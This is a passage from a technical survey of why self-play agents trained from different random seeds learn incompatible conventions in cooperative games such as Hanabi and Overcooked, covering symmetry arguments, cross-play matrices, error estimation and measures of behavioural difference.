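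The same process could produce a hint convention in Hanabi. Suppose that early in training a player happens to give red hints slightly more often when the partner's newest card is playable. Playing the newest card after a red hint then yields slightly more reward than it otherwise would, so the next update makes that response more likely. This makes the red hint more useful in that situation. With another seed, the same thing may happen with blue hints.

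In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) observed similar reinforcement in language models, even though the models' weights never changed. They created groups of 24 agents, all running the same model, and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent had to name one of ten letters and scored points if its partner named the same one. The agents could adapt only because each one's prompt listed its own last five rounds. In three of the four models tested, the whole group agreed on one letter by about the fifteenth round. In a version with two letters, agents running one of the models repeated their letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a successful first round and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after a failed one.

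### The symmetry argument

Feedback explains why every run commits itself to something. How often runs commit to each alternative is a separate matter, and when the alternatives differ only in their labels, a general argument settles it. The argument has three premises:

- The game does not distinguish the labels. In Hanabi, exchanging red and blue everywhere changes neither the rules nor the scores. The ranks are different, since players must stack them in order from 1 to 5.
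- The initial weights do not distinguish them. For every network the program might start with, it is equally likely to start with one that behaves the same way except for the exchange of red and blue.
- The learning rule does not distinguish them. If the initial network and all the games are relabelled, every update is the relabelled version of what it would have been.

Any run that ends at a policy π starts from particular weights and goes through a particular series of deals and action choices. By the first two premises, the relabelled weights and the relabelled series are just as likely. By the third, they lead to the relabelled version of π. Every way of reaching π therefore has an equally likely counterpart that reaches the relabelled policy, so the two policies are equally common across seeds.

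*Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (2026) proves a general form of this for any group of transformations. If the transformations leave the distribution of initial weights unchanged, and applying them before training gives the same result as applying them after, then they also leave the distribution of trained weights unchanged. The paper applies this result to reorderings of a network's hidden units. According to the paper, the training algorithms stochastic gradient descent and Adam meet the second requirement if reordering the units does not change the loss on any batch, the algorithm's running averages start at zero, interchangeable weights share settings such as the learning rate, and the stopping rule does not depend on the order of the units.

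The conclusion applies to the whole collection of seeds, not to any one run. Every finished policy in the matching game strongly favours one action, although the learning method favours neither. Treutlein and colleagues call a learning algorithm equivariant if its distribution over policies does not depend on the labels. They note that self-play may have this property and still produce policies that fail when paired with each other, because the property spreads the runs evenly over the alternatives. A program that always broke ties by choosing the first action on its list would send every seed to A. Its runs would all work together, but only if everyone listed the actions in the same order.

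### Testing the premise about the network

The premise about initial weights depends on how the network represents the labels. The usual method is one-hot encoding, which gives each colour or action its own position in a list, then puts a 1 in the position that applies and a 0 in the others. Exchanging red and blue then swaps two positions in the list. Treutlein and colleagues conjecture that self-play with one-hot encoding and random initial weights is equivariant if the training algorithm also treats all positions alike, but they leave the proof to future work.

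Part of the proof exists for supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) gives the exact condition. The inputs must enter the network only through a fully connected first layer, in which every input has a weight to every unit, and all those weights must be drawn independently from the same distribution. Then shuffling the inputs, training the network and undoing the shuffle gives the same distribution of trained networks as training without the shuffle, because rearranging the columns of a table of independent, identically distributed weights leaves the table just as likely.

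Exchanging red and blue in Hanabi also exchanges two actions, "hint red" and "hint blue", so the weights leading to the outputs must be interchangeable too. By the same reasoning, they are if the program draws them independently from the same distribution. Independence isn't necessary, though. Some programs start from a random orthogonal matrix, whose entries depend on one another, but shuffling its columns doesn't change its distribution.

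The premise can fail in several ways. If a programmer encodes the five colours as the numbers 1 to 5 in a single input, colour 5 initially affects the network more strongly than colour 1, and swapping the two no longer just reorders the inputs. Hand-assigned initial weights can also favour a label. So can starting from a network already trained on something else, because every new run then starts with the same bias towards certain labels.

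Agents that run on language models inherit preferences from the model. When Ashery and colleagues let groups of these agents choose from the whole alphabet, the groups consistently settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. Without A in the list, agents running two of the models showed no significant preference in their first choice, but their groups still settled on some letters much more often than others. The bias appeared once the agents had a history to respond to. In one test, an agent named M and then Q while its partners named Q and then M, so both rounds failed. It chose M next with probability 0.848. When the two letters were swapped throughout this history, it chose Q with probability 0.451. A strategy that ignored the labels would have given the same probability in both cases.

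The symmetry argument therefore does not predict how often groups of this kind settle on each convention. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies the same sort of naming game with GPT-4o and treats it as an open question whether a consensus reflects reasoning, bias or chance. For networks that start from fresh random weights and use one-hot inputs, chance is the natural explanation.

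### How many versions a convention has

If all three premises hold and a convention has k distinct relabelled versions, two runs that both learn that convention will learn the same version with probability 1/k. Hu and colleagues tested a matching game with ten levers, nine with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.9. Policies trained by self-play learned to get a reward of 1 but failed when paired with policies from different seeds. By the symmetry argument, each run is equally likely to settle on any of the nine better levers, so two policies from different seeds should get an average reward of 1/9, or about 0.11.

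The number of possible conventions grows quickly when a convention uses several labels at once. Suppose a Hanabi convention uses each of the five colours to indicate a different one of the five positions in the partner's hand. There are 5! = 120 ways to assign the colours to the positions, so two runs that learn this kind of convention agree completely with probability 1/120. On average they agree about one colour out of five, and in 44 of the 120 cases they agree about none. If four players from four different runs form a team, the probability that they all agree completely is 1/120³, or about one in 1.7 million.

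A convention has fewer than 120 versions if it treats some colours alike. If it gives one colour a special meaning and treats the other four alike, it has five. If it treats all colours alike, it has one, and relabelling the colours cannot make two agents that use it incompatible. Hu and colleagues found such a convention in one of the agents they trained with Other-Play, a method that randomly relabels the colours during training. The agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. It was the worst partner for their best Other-Play agent, which used colour hints mainly to mark cards worth keeping. The two agents used colour hints for different purposes, whichever colour was named, so relabelling the colours could not make them compatible.

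### Relabelled, structurally different and undertrained policies

Policies from different seeds can fail when paired for more than one reason. One is that they may have learned relabelled versions of the same convention, which get equal self-play scores because relabelling does not change the rewards. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal "on" or "off" to Bob, who then guesses the animal. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. "On" can mean either cat or dog, and the team scores 10 with either code if both players use the same one. If Alice uses one code and Bob uses the other, they always score −10.

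Conventions can also differ in structure, so that no relabelling turns one into the other. Treutlein and colleagues use a game with two levers and two rounds, in which the players score 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't. Players who follow fixed plans can reach the maximum score of 2 in four ways: lever 1 twice, lever 2 twice, lever 1 and then 2, or lever 2 and then 1. Swapping the levers' names turns "1, 1" into "2, 2" and "1, 2" into "2, 1", but it can't turn a plan that repeats a lever into one that switches. A player with the plan "1, 1" scores −2 with a partner who plays "2, 2", and 0 with a partner who plays "1, 2" or "2, 1", because they match in only one of the two rounds.

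The symmetry argument implies that "1, 1" is as common as "2, 2", but it doesn't determine how often runs learn to repeat rather than switch, which depends on the basins of attraction. A network uses most of the same weights in both rounds, so an early preference for lever 1 probably carries over into the second round and makes repeating easier to find. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies in each of two games, using a version of Other-Play. In the two-round game, some runs learned to repeat after a successful first round and others learned to switch. In a three-round game, in which one player has an extra task at the end, a single policy dominated.

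Overcooked also has such conventions. In Coordination Ring, the cooks can move clockwise or anticlockwise. These are relabelled versions of each other only if mirroring the kitchen leaves the arrangement of pots, onion supplies, dish racks and serving counters unchanged. Otherwise one direction may be faster or easier to learn, and more seeds may lead to it.

When basins differ in size, the chance that two runs agree has a simple formula. If a run learns convention i with probability bᵢ, and that convention has kᵢ equally likely versions, then two runs agree completely with probability

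Σ bᵢ² / kᵢ

Suppose that 90 per cent of Hanabi runs learn a convention with 120 equally likely versions and 10 per cent learn one with a single version. The probability that two independent runs learn the same version of the same convention is 0.81/120 + 0.01/1, or about 0.017. The rarer convention accounts for more than half of this probability, because any two runs that learn it agree.

Finally, a run may have learned less well than the others. In the worked example, a run that stopped after two updates would choose A with probability 0.726. It would earn 0.602 with its own copy and 0.726 with a finished policy that always chooses A, so an undertrained policy can do better with a stronger partner than with itself. But when two policies follow clashing conventions, more training makes the result worse, as the last column of the table shows.

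Poor learning cannot explain the worst results in Hanabi. The four-player teams that Forkel and colleagues trained with a low entropy coefficient scored almost nothing when agents from different seeds played together. Yet the standard error of their average self-play score was only 0.04 points, so the seeds were about equally skilled. In other cases, a run can both learn a different convention and score worse. In the penalty game, a run that settles on the safe action follows a structurally different convention from the other runs and earns only 2 instead of 10.

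### Seeds outside cooperative games

Seeds also matter in other kinds of machine learning, but the effects are usually milder. For example, nine of Pollack and Blair's first ten backgammon runs failed to produce a competitive player, but a better training schedule was enough to fix this.

Neural networks also have a harmless symmetry. The hidden units within a layer can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the function the network computes. A layer of 40 units has 40! such arrangements, more than 10⁴⁷, and training is equally likely to produce any of them, by the argument in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*. Two networks with completely different weights may therefore behave identically, so comparing weights alone is a poor way to tell whether two seeds led to different policies.

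Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, describe a consensus in deep learning that the different solutions a network can settle into compute similar functions. There is good reason to expect this in supervised learning, because the training examples fix the labels. A network that consistently called cats dogs would still be wrong. But in the game with Alice and Bob, the only standard for Alice's signals is how Bob currently interprets them, which he learned in the same run. Supervised networks from different seeds still disagree on some inputs, and engineers use this to make predictions more accurate by averaging several networks.

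Even a single agent trained by reinforcement learning can have several equally good solutions available. Fu and colleagues note that policies with similar rewards can behave very differently, and give the example of an agent crossing a five-by-five grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. They draw five optimal policies, some of which stay near the diagonal while others follow the edges. If only the number of moves counts, there are 70 equally short routes, since the agent can make its four moves right and four moves down in any order. One seed may lead to a route along the top edge and another to a route down the left side. Because the agent has no partner to coordinate with, either route works equally well.

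## How to tell whether two trained policies differ

Two policies can differ in how they act or in which partners they can work with, and one difference does not imply the other. Two cooks in Overcooked may take different routes around the kitchen and still cooperate well. In Hanabi, players who agree on nearly every move may lose because they read one hint differently. Researchers therefore compare the policies' actions in the same situations and also pair the policies to see how they score together.

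### The cross-play matrix

Suppose S training runs of a two-player game differ only in their seeds. Let M(i, j) be the average score when the policy from run i plays in the first seat and the policy from run j in the second. These scores form a table with S rows and S columns, the cross-play matrix. Its diagonal holds the self-play scores, and every other entry comes from a mixed pair. Wolski and colleagues give the usual summary figures:

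- mean self-play score: SP = (1/S) × Σ M(i, i), summed over all i
- mean cross-play score: XP = 1/(S(S − 1)) × Σ M(i, j), summed over all i and j with i ≠ j
- gap: SP − XP

M(i, j) and M(j, i) can differ because the two seats may involve different jobs. The score for a pair of runs is the average of M(i, j) and M(j, i).

In the matching game, suppose that runs 1 to 3 settle on A and run 4 settles on B:

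| | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (A) | Run 3 (A) | Run 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (A)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (A)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (A)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Run 4 (B)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the twelve off-diagonal entries are 1 and six are 0, so SP is 1, XP is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5. The same three figures arise in a game with four rounds, each worth a quarter of a point for a match, when four runs learn the sequences AAAA, AABB, ABAB and ABBA. Any two of these sequences match in exactly two rounds, so all twelve off-diagonal entries are 0.5. The runs relate to one another quite differently in the two games, so leaving out run 4 closes the gap completely in the matching game, while leaving out any one run in the four-round game doesn't change any of the three figures.

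For this reason papers should print the whole matrix. Hu and colleagues printed it for twelve Hanabi players trained with Other-Play, three seeds for each of four network designs. Mixed pairs averaged 15.32 points, or 18.28 without the worst player. Each player takes part in 22 of the 132 mixed entries, so the worst player must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven. Yet it played well with copies of itself, scoring close to 24 as the others did with theirs. The matrix also shows that the three players with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with one another.

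Wolski and colleagues observed that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a small sample of seeds can miss a whole cluster. If one run in ten learns a particular convention, four seeds will miss it 66 per cent of the time, and eight seeds will miss it 43 per cent of the time.

### Pairs that share a seed

Four runs give 12 mixed entries, and ten runs give 90. Entries that share a run tend to rise and fall together, because a run with an unusual convention lowers its whole row and column. Forkel and colleagues point out that papers in this field commonly make the mistake of treating the entries as independent and dividing their standard deviation by the square root of their number to get a standard error. The average is still unbiased.

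Suppose that three quarters of all seeds lead to A and one quarter to B. The true mean cross-play score is then 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The mean from the matrix above is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.15 by the common formula. Repeating the whole experiment many times, with four new seeds each time, would give averages with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the error bar is little more than half as long as it should be.

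Forkel and colleagues address this problem by using each run in only one pairing. Then 2m runs give m separate pairs, and in a game for n players, m × n runs give m separate teams. Each team's score is its average over all seatings, and the ordinary formula for the standard error applies, with m as the sample size.

Using only separate pairs makes the estimate less precise. In the example, four runs make only two separate pairs, whose average has a standard deviation of 0.34 instead of 0.27. Getting back to 0.27 would take about seven runs. The loss is largest when all conventions are equally common, because then no run is a better partner than any other on average, and entries that share a run are uncorrelated. In that case, the average over separate pairs has S − 1 times the variance of the average over all pairs. One compromise is to report the average over all pairs with the standard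 error from separate pairs. This standard error tends to be too large, which is safer than one that is too small.

Forkel and colleagues used the remedy for their plots, with 48 runs per setting in Overcooked but only four (two pairs) in two-player Hanabi. For their main table of Hanabi results, they kept the common formula, partly to match earlier papers and partly to limit computation. With four players and four runs, every mixed team consists of the same four policies, so the 24 entries are 24 seatings of one team. The standard error of 0.02 on the four-player score of 0.31 therefore measures variation between seatings, not between seeds. The four policies clearly failed together, but the standard error doesn't show how differently another four might score.

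Putting each run in only one pair improves the error bar but does not reduce the influence of weak runs, although Wolski and colleagues suggest that it does. One of their implementations produced three weak runs out of eight, and they warn that these would enter a disproportionate number of pairings if every run played every other. At least one weak run appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, or 64 per cent, but dividing the eight runs into four pairs at random gives the same expected share.

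### Comparing actions

A cross-play score doesn't show what the policies did. To see this, Hu and colleagues made response tables for individual Hanabi players, using 1,000 games of each player with a copy of itself. Each row stands for an action by the partner, such as a hint of a certain colour, and the entries show how often the player answered with each of its own actions. In these tables, one player hinted the fifth colour to get its partner to discard the first card, while a player from another run took the same hint as advice to play the second card. People can read conventions like these from a response table, but the table averages over all hands and includes only the partner's last move, so it can't show a convention that depends on the cards or on earlier hints.

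Another method is to put both policies in the same situations and count how often they choose different actions. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (Jeon and Kim, 2023) did this with eleven Hanabi players from one learning program, on about 86,000 situations. The correlation between how often two players disagreed and their score as a pair was −0.978. One player scored an ordinary 19.58 with a copy of itself but failed with all ten others, and clustering the players by their disagreements also separated it from the rest. This player probably accounts for much of the correlation, since it is in ten of the 55 pairs. The correlation is therefore good evidence that large disagreements go with failure, but weaker evidence that small ones predict small losses.

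Counting treats a policy that slightly prefers one action like a policy that always takes it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities themselves. For N policies π1, …, πN, let π̄ be their average, so that π̄(a | s) is the mean probability of action a in state s. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses this formula for a whole population:

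JSD = average over states s of [ H(π̄(· | s)) − (1/N) × Σ H(πj(· | s)) ]

H is the entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The first term measures how varied the population's actions are overall, and the second subtracts the part that comes from each policy's own randomness. A population of identical policies therefore scores 0, however randomly they act. With natural logarithms, two policies that always choose different actions score log 2, or 0.69. If each chooses its own most likely action with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1, they score 0.37. The states are pooled from the self-play games of all the policies, so the comparison includes how each policy acts in states that only the others normally reach.

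A population can have a high divergence and still contain near-duplicates. If four policies always go left and four always go up, the population has a divergence of 0.69, although every policy has three exact copies. The same paper therefore also reports the divergence of the closest pair, which would be 0 in this example. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, one population of eight had a divergence of 0.200, but its closest pair had only 0.005.

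Instead of single actions, one can compare whole trajectories, the complete records of states and actions in a game. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, define a measure with a discount γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the game counts at once. For step t of a recorded game, they compute

δ(i, t) = Π πi(a(t′) | s(t′))^(γ^|t − t′|), multiplied over all steps t′

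δ(i, t) is the probability that policy i gives to the recorded actions, with less weight on steps further from t. The measure averages log(δ(i, t) / δ̄(t)) over the policies, the games each one produces and the steps in each game, where δ̄(t) is the mean of δ(i, t) over all the policies. At γ = 0 each step counts separately, and at γ = 1 the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the policies' distributions over whole games.

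### Comparing scores with the same partners

Two policies that act differently may still be interchangeable as teammates. One way to check is to score both policies with the same fixed set of partners and measure the distance between them as the average absolute difference in their scores with each partner. With the four runs of the matching game as partners, runs 1 and 2 earn identical scores, so their distance is 0, while runs 1 and 4 have a distance of 1. In the four-round game, every two runs have a distance of 0.25. These distances distinguish the two games, although their mean cross-play scores are equal.

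The distance between two policies depends heavily on which partners they are tested with. If every partner follows convention A, a policy that follows B and a policy that follows C both score zero with all of them. The distance between the two policies is then 0, even though they would also fail with each other.

Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, sort policies into groups using the cross-play matrix alone. They first adjust each mixed score for skill:

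s(i, j) = [M(i, j) + M(j, i)] / [M(i, i) + M(j, j)]

A value of 1 means that two runs earn as much in mixed pairs as they do on average with their own partners. A clustering algorithm then chooses the number of groups and divides the runs into groups of highly similar runs. In the matching game, it should put runs 1 to 3 in one group and run 4 in another.

### Different movements, perfect cooperation

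All the measures based on actions can count harmless variety as a difference between policies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) notes that statistical divergences ignore the reward, so they count two routes through a kitchen as different even if the choice doesn't affect the task. Published figures for Overcooked fit this criticism. For populations built from different seeds, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a divergence of 0.261 in Cramped Room and 0.281 in Forced Coordination. When Gessler and colleagues paired seeds from their own training program, the mixed pairs lost 2 points in Cramped Room and 61 in Forced Coordination. The comparison is rough because the policies come from different programs, but the losses differed greatly between the two layouts even though the divergences were nearly equal.

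Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, give the example of two chefs who follow different paths but both only carry onions. They compare written descriptions of behaviour. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists measures how much the descriptions differ in meaning. This avoids treating different routes as different behaviours, but it measures the text rather than the policy. In their method, a language model writes a program to match an existing description, so they need a separate check that the program behaves as described. Policies from self-play come without descriptions, so someone would have to write them.

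### One decisive moment

The opposite problem arises when two policies differ only at one crucial step. Suppose two deterministic policies play a 400-step game and differ only at the step where each must choose a side on which to pass the other. If they choose incompatible sides, they lose the game. With γ = 0, the trajectory measure gives 0.69/400, or about 0.002, which makes the policies look nearly identical. With γ = 1, it gives 0.69, the maximum for two policies, because they never produce the same game.

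The maximum is no more informative. With γ = 1, two policies that differ only in which way a cook faces while the soup is boiling also get 0.69. Lupu and colleagues introduced the discount because such trivial differences can saturate the measure. But no value of γ can separate a harmless difference from one that makes the team fail, since the formula doesn't include the reward. Having the two policies play a single game together would show which kind of difference they have.

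Once a mixed pair has failed, comparing actions in individual states can help find the cause. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* does this for a cook in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, facing up and holding an onion. Some policies in the population are more likely to move up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others are more likely to move right, which starts an anticlockwise one. An average over all states would obscure this difference by including many unimportant choices.

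### Low scores without clashing conventions

Mixed pairs can also fail when there is no convention to disagree about. Gessler and colleagues show this with the Button Game, a version of the cat-and-dog game in which Alice presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, Bob can tell which animal it is from whether the bulb's number is odd or even. Ten pairs trained by self-play succeeded with their own partners but failed in mixed pairs, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices.

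Researchers can test whether unfamiliar states cause the gap by training the policies on more states without letting them practise together. In Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues collected states from games between policies from different runs and used them as starting positions. Each policy still trained only with itself, so it never learned from another's responses. In Forced Coordination the gap fell from 61 points to 8, so unfamiliar states had caused most of it, rather than incompatible conventions. The runs were no longer strictly independent, however, because they shared starting positions.

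Weak play also lowers mixed scores. The undertrained policy from the worked example scores 0.602 with its own copy, 0.726 with a finished policy that always chooses A, and 0.274 with one that always chooses B. Ni and colleagues' formula gives it a similarity of 0.91 to the A policy and 0.34 to the B policy, so the formula distinguishes weak play from a clash. It becomes unreliable when both self-play scores are near zero.

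Jeon and Kim instead check whether the mixed score falls below both self-play scores. Here, 0.726 lies between 0.602 and 1, as one would expect when a weak player joins a strong one, while 0.274 lies below both. By this test, all 55 of their mixed Hanabi pairs failed, although most scored above 10 points. As a simpler precaution, Wolski and colleagues discarded every implementation with a low average self-play score before computing cross-play. Because they applied the threshold to averages, individual weak runs could still be included.

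Action divergence does not measure skill. *CooT* (2025), which trains agents to adapt to a partner during play, compared its training partners with its test partners in Coordination Ring. Their average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.331, but a policy that acted at random was only 0.298 from the test partners. This can happen because, with six actions, a uniformly random policy is 0.45 from any deterministic policy, while two deterministic policies are 0.69 apart in states where they choose different actions. If they disagree in more than about two thirds of states, they are further from each other than from random play.

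Finally, a policy may fail with strangers because its training rewarded failure, as in some methods for producing diverse partners. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested such methods in a grid game where both players lose 0.1 points for every step that either spends in the top left square. The paper attributes the low cross-play scores there to sabotage, though they looked like the result of incompatible conventions. The paper's own method removes the incentive to sabotage. Policies trained with it kept high cross-play scores in Cramped Room, which suggests that this kitchen has few incompatible ways to play.

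Sabotage makes every score-based measure misleading. Comparing policies on states from self-play may also miss it, because a policy that sabotages other partners can behave normally with its own. Detecting it requires checking whether the action that lowers the score in mixed games would be useful with some other partner. A hint that means "discard" to one player and "play" to another is useful with a partner who shares the convention, but standing in the penalty square is not useful with any partner. Ordinary self-play gives a policy no reason to learn sabotage, since training doesn't use its scores with unfamiliar partners.

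### Choosing a measure

For cooperation, the cross-play matrix comes first because it is the only direct test of whether two policies work together. The other measures help explain its entries. A high mixed score with a large action divergence points to harmless differences in style. A low mixed score with a small divergence suggests one decisive disagreement, or sabotage that appears only with partners a policy didn't train with. When the score is low and the divergence is large, the cause may be conventions, unfamiliar states or weak play, and only further tests can distinguish these causes.

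| Measure | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-play score | How much do these policies earn together? | Unfamiliar states, weak play and sabotage resemble clashing conventions |
| Cross-play divided by self-play | Do they lose more than their skill explains? | Sabotage; self-play scores near zero |
| Scores with common partners | Are they interchangeable for these partners? | Partners with whom both policies fail |
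| Response table | How does a policy answer each action? | Conventions that depend on more than the last move |
| Action divergence | How differently do they act in the same states? | Harmless variety; rare but decisive choices; random play |
| Whole-trajectory divergence | How much do the games they produce overlap? | Trivial differences at a single step |

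## How far seeds diverge in the games that have been tested

When players trained in separate runs of ordinary self-play are put on the same team, the team can lose almost all of its score or none of it. Both results occur in Hanabi under the same rules, but with different learning programs.

### Hanabi

The mixed teams in the Hanabi Challenge came from ACHA (Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent), a program whose network has a memory of earlier turns. Bard and colleagues trained it 50 times for two players and 30 times for four, with fixed settings. About a third of the two-player runs stalled below 15 points, but the pairing test used only the ten best runs, so weak play explains little of the mixed teams' failure. In the four-player test, each mixed team had three copies of a player from one run and one player from another, and that one player was enough to ruin the score. Overall, mixed teams scored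 slightly above zero.

The scoring rule makes the collapse look more complete than it may have been. A team that plays twelve cards correctly and then loses its third life scores 0, but it would have scored 12 under the rule used in many earlier Hanabi studies. Bard and colleagues note that the choice of rule may matter little for copies of one player but matters considerably for mixed teams. An average near zero means that almost every mixed team lost all its lives, though those teams may have played some cards correctly first.

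The players used hints for different purposes. When the ACHA player whose colour hints meant "discard" gave a hint of any colour, its partner discarded the fourth card about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent of moves overall. This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling the colours could not have made it match the other player's convention, which used each colour to indicate a different card to play. Runs also differed in which card a rank hint marked as playable.

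Hu and colleagues found a similarly large drop in score among stronger players. They trained twelve two-player teams with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. The teams averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The two players that used the fifth colour differently, one to mean "discard" and the other to mean "play", belong to this group.

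These runs differed in network design as well as seed. Hu and colleagues used four designs with three seeds each, so only 24 of the 132 mixed entries in the cross-play matrix pair players of the same design. Hanabi scores can't be negative, so those 24 averaged at most 2.52 × 132 / 24, or 13.9 points, which would require every other pair to have scored zero. Changing the seed alone therefore lowered the score by at least 10 points on average, and probably by much more.

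The same paper reports a much smaller loss for a SAD player that was already public. It scored 23.99 with a copy of itself and 20.99 with players that differed only in their seed. But Hu and colleagues had chosen this player for its cross-play score, so it was probably better than a typical one. It may also have come from a version of SAD with an extra training task, predicting whether a card is playable, safe to discard or unknown.

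When Hu and colleagues trained twelve teams with that extra task, the self-play score barely changed, at 24.09, but the cross-play score rose to 17.65. One of the twelve players scored only about half a point with the others. Excluding that player, the cross-play average is 21.09, almost the same as the public player's. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages players to rely on grounded information, what a hint literally establishes about the cards.

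Runs of Rainbow, the second learning program that Bard and colleagues tested, all arrived at nearly the same strategy. Rainbow estimates the value of each action, and its network takes as input only the current situation and the last move. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained two-player agents in five separate runs. The agents averaged 18.55 points in self-play and 18.80 in cross-play, and all ten mixed pairs scored between 18.3 and 19.4. The scores were this close even though the runs varied in length from 37.5 to 55 million steps.

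Rainbow players mostly give rank hints and seldom give colour hints. A rank hint typically means that the partner's newest card is playable. If every rank hint means this, the convention has only one version, so any two runs that learn it agree.

Players that agree with one another can still score poorly with other kinds of partners. Canaan and colleagues also paired the Rainbow players with hand-written programs based on simple, human-inspired rules. Two of these programs, IGGI and Piers, scored 16.85 points together, but the Rainbow players averaged only about 4 points with IGGI and 8 with Piers.

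Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons, both speculative, why Rainbow runs converge. First, Rainbow's short memory greatly reduces the number of possible strategies. Second, early random play nearly always loses all three lives, so the estimated value of every action falls towards zero, and different runs may begin learning from nearly the same estimates. Short memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ACHA's colour conventions were responses to the partner's last move, which Rainbow also sees.

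The table compares these results with those of the four-player teams that Forkel and colleagues trained with a low entropy coefficient. A high self-play score does not guarantee a high cross-play score. Four of the five groups scored about 24 in self-play, but their cross-play scores ranged from 0.31 to 20.99.

| Hanabi players | Players per team | Differences between runs | Self-play | Cross-play |
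|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | seed, network design | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with the extra task (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | seed, network design | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Public SAD player, chosen for cross-play (Hu and colleagues) | 2 | seed | 23.99 | 20.99 |
| Rainbow (Canaan and colleagues) | 2 | seed, length of training | 18.55 | 18.80 |
| PPO, low entropy coefficient (Forkel and colleagues) | 4 | seed | 24.59 | 0.31 |

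### Overcooked with the whole kitchen in view

When Carroll and colleagues introduced Overcooked as a benchmark, they found that self-play agents did much worse with people, and with networks trained to imitate people, than with their own copies. This result left open whether two self-play agents trained from different seeds would also do badly together.

Gessler and colleagues tested the original agents in Cramped Room, the simplest layout. When the human player put plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress, although they could do every remaining step. They stood in corners or kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. This looks more like a failure to choose useful actions than a different plan for making soup.

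One likely cause is that the original game has no randomness and always starts the same way, so a fixed list of moves can be optimal. A partner who takes a slightly different path, or arrives a step late, can put a cook that has learned one such list in a situation it has never seen.

To test this explanation, Gessler and colleagues trained ten seeds on each layout by ordinary self-play and ten more with the mixed starting states described earlier. In the second group, each policy still practised only with a copy of itself. The program saved every tenth state from games between the ten policies in a shared store and drew starting positions from it at random. It repeated the collection over ten rounds. Both groups had the same total training.

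| Layout | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, mixed states | Cross-play, mixed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, agents trained from different seeds worked together almost perfectly without any help. In Coordination Ring, an ordinary mixed pair lost 118 points, or about six soups per game. The averages don't show how much pairs differed. In Counter Circuit, some mixed pairs did as well as pairs from the same run, while others failed entirely.

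Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gaps come mostly from unfamiliar states and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The results for Forced Coordination strongly support this, but gaps of 71 and 44 points remain in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Mixed states also raised the self-play scores in these two layouts, so comparing the losses as shares of the self-play score is fairer. The share lost fell from 55 to 26 per cent in Coordination Ring and from 64 to 24 per cent in Counter Circuit. Unfamiliar states thus account for roughly half of the loss in the first and 60 per cent in the second. These estimates may be too high, since the shared store could have led the runs to learn similar habits.

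Incompatible conventions probably explain some of what remains in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues suspect that the layout has two equally good strategies, and cooks circling in opposite directions would block each other no matter how many states they had practised.

### Overcooked with a hidden recipe

In the redesigned game, OvercookedV2, the cooks need to share information. There are several ingredients, and the program draws a recipe at random. A display shows the recipe, but only to a cook who is close enough to see it. Starting positions can also vary, so a fixed list of moves no longer works. Gessler and colleagues built three kinds of kitchen, each in a simple and a more complex version:

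- In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the recipe can press a button that shows it to the partner for a while. Pressing the button costs points. The cook can also signal for free, for example by placing an ingredient on a counter, but only a partner who knows the code will understand.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Two strangers could use this feedback to work out a code during the game.
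- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can put ingredients into the pot, and the partner can infer the recipe from them.

Agents trained from ten seeds learned each layout well, with average self-play scores between about 145 and 195. Cross-play scores were far lower, and most were negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

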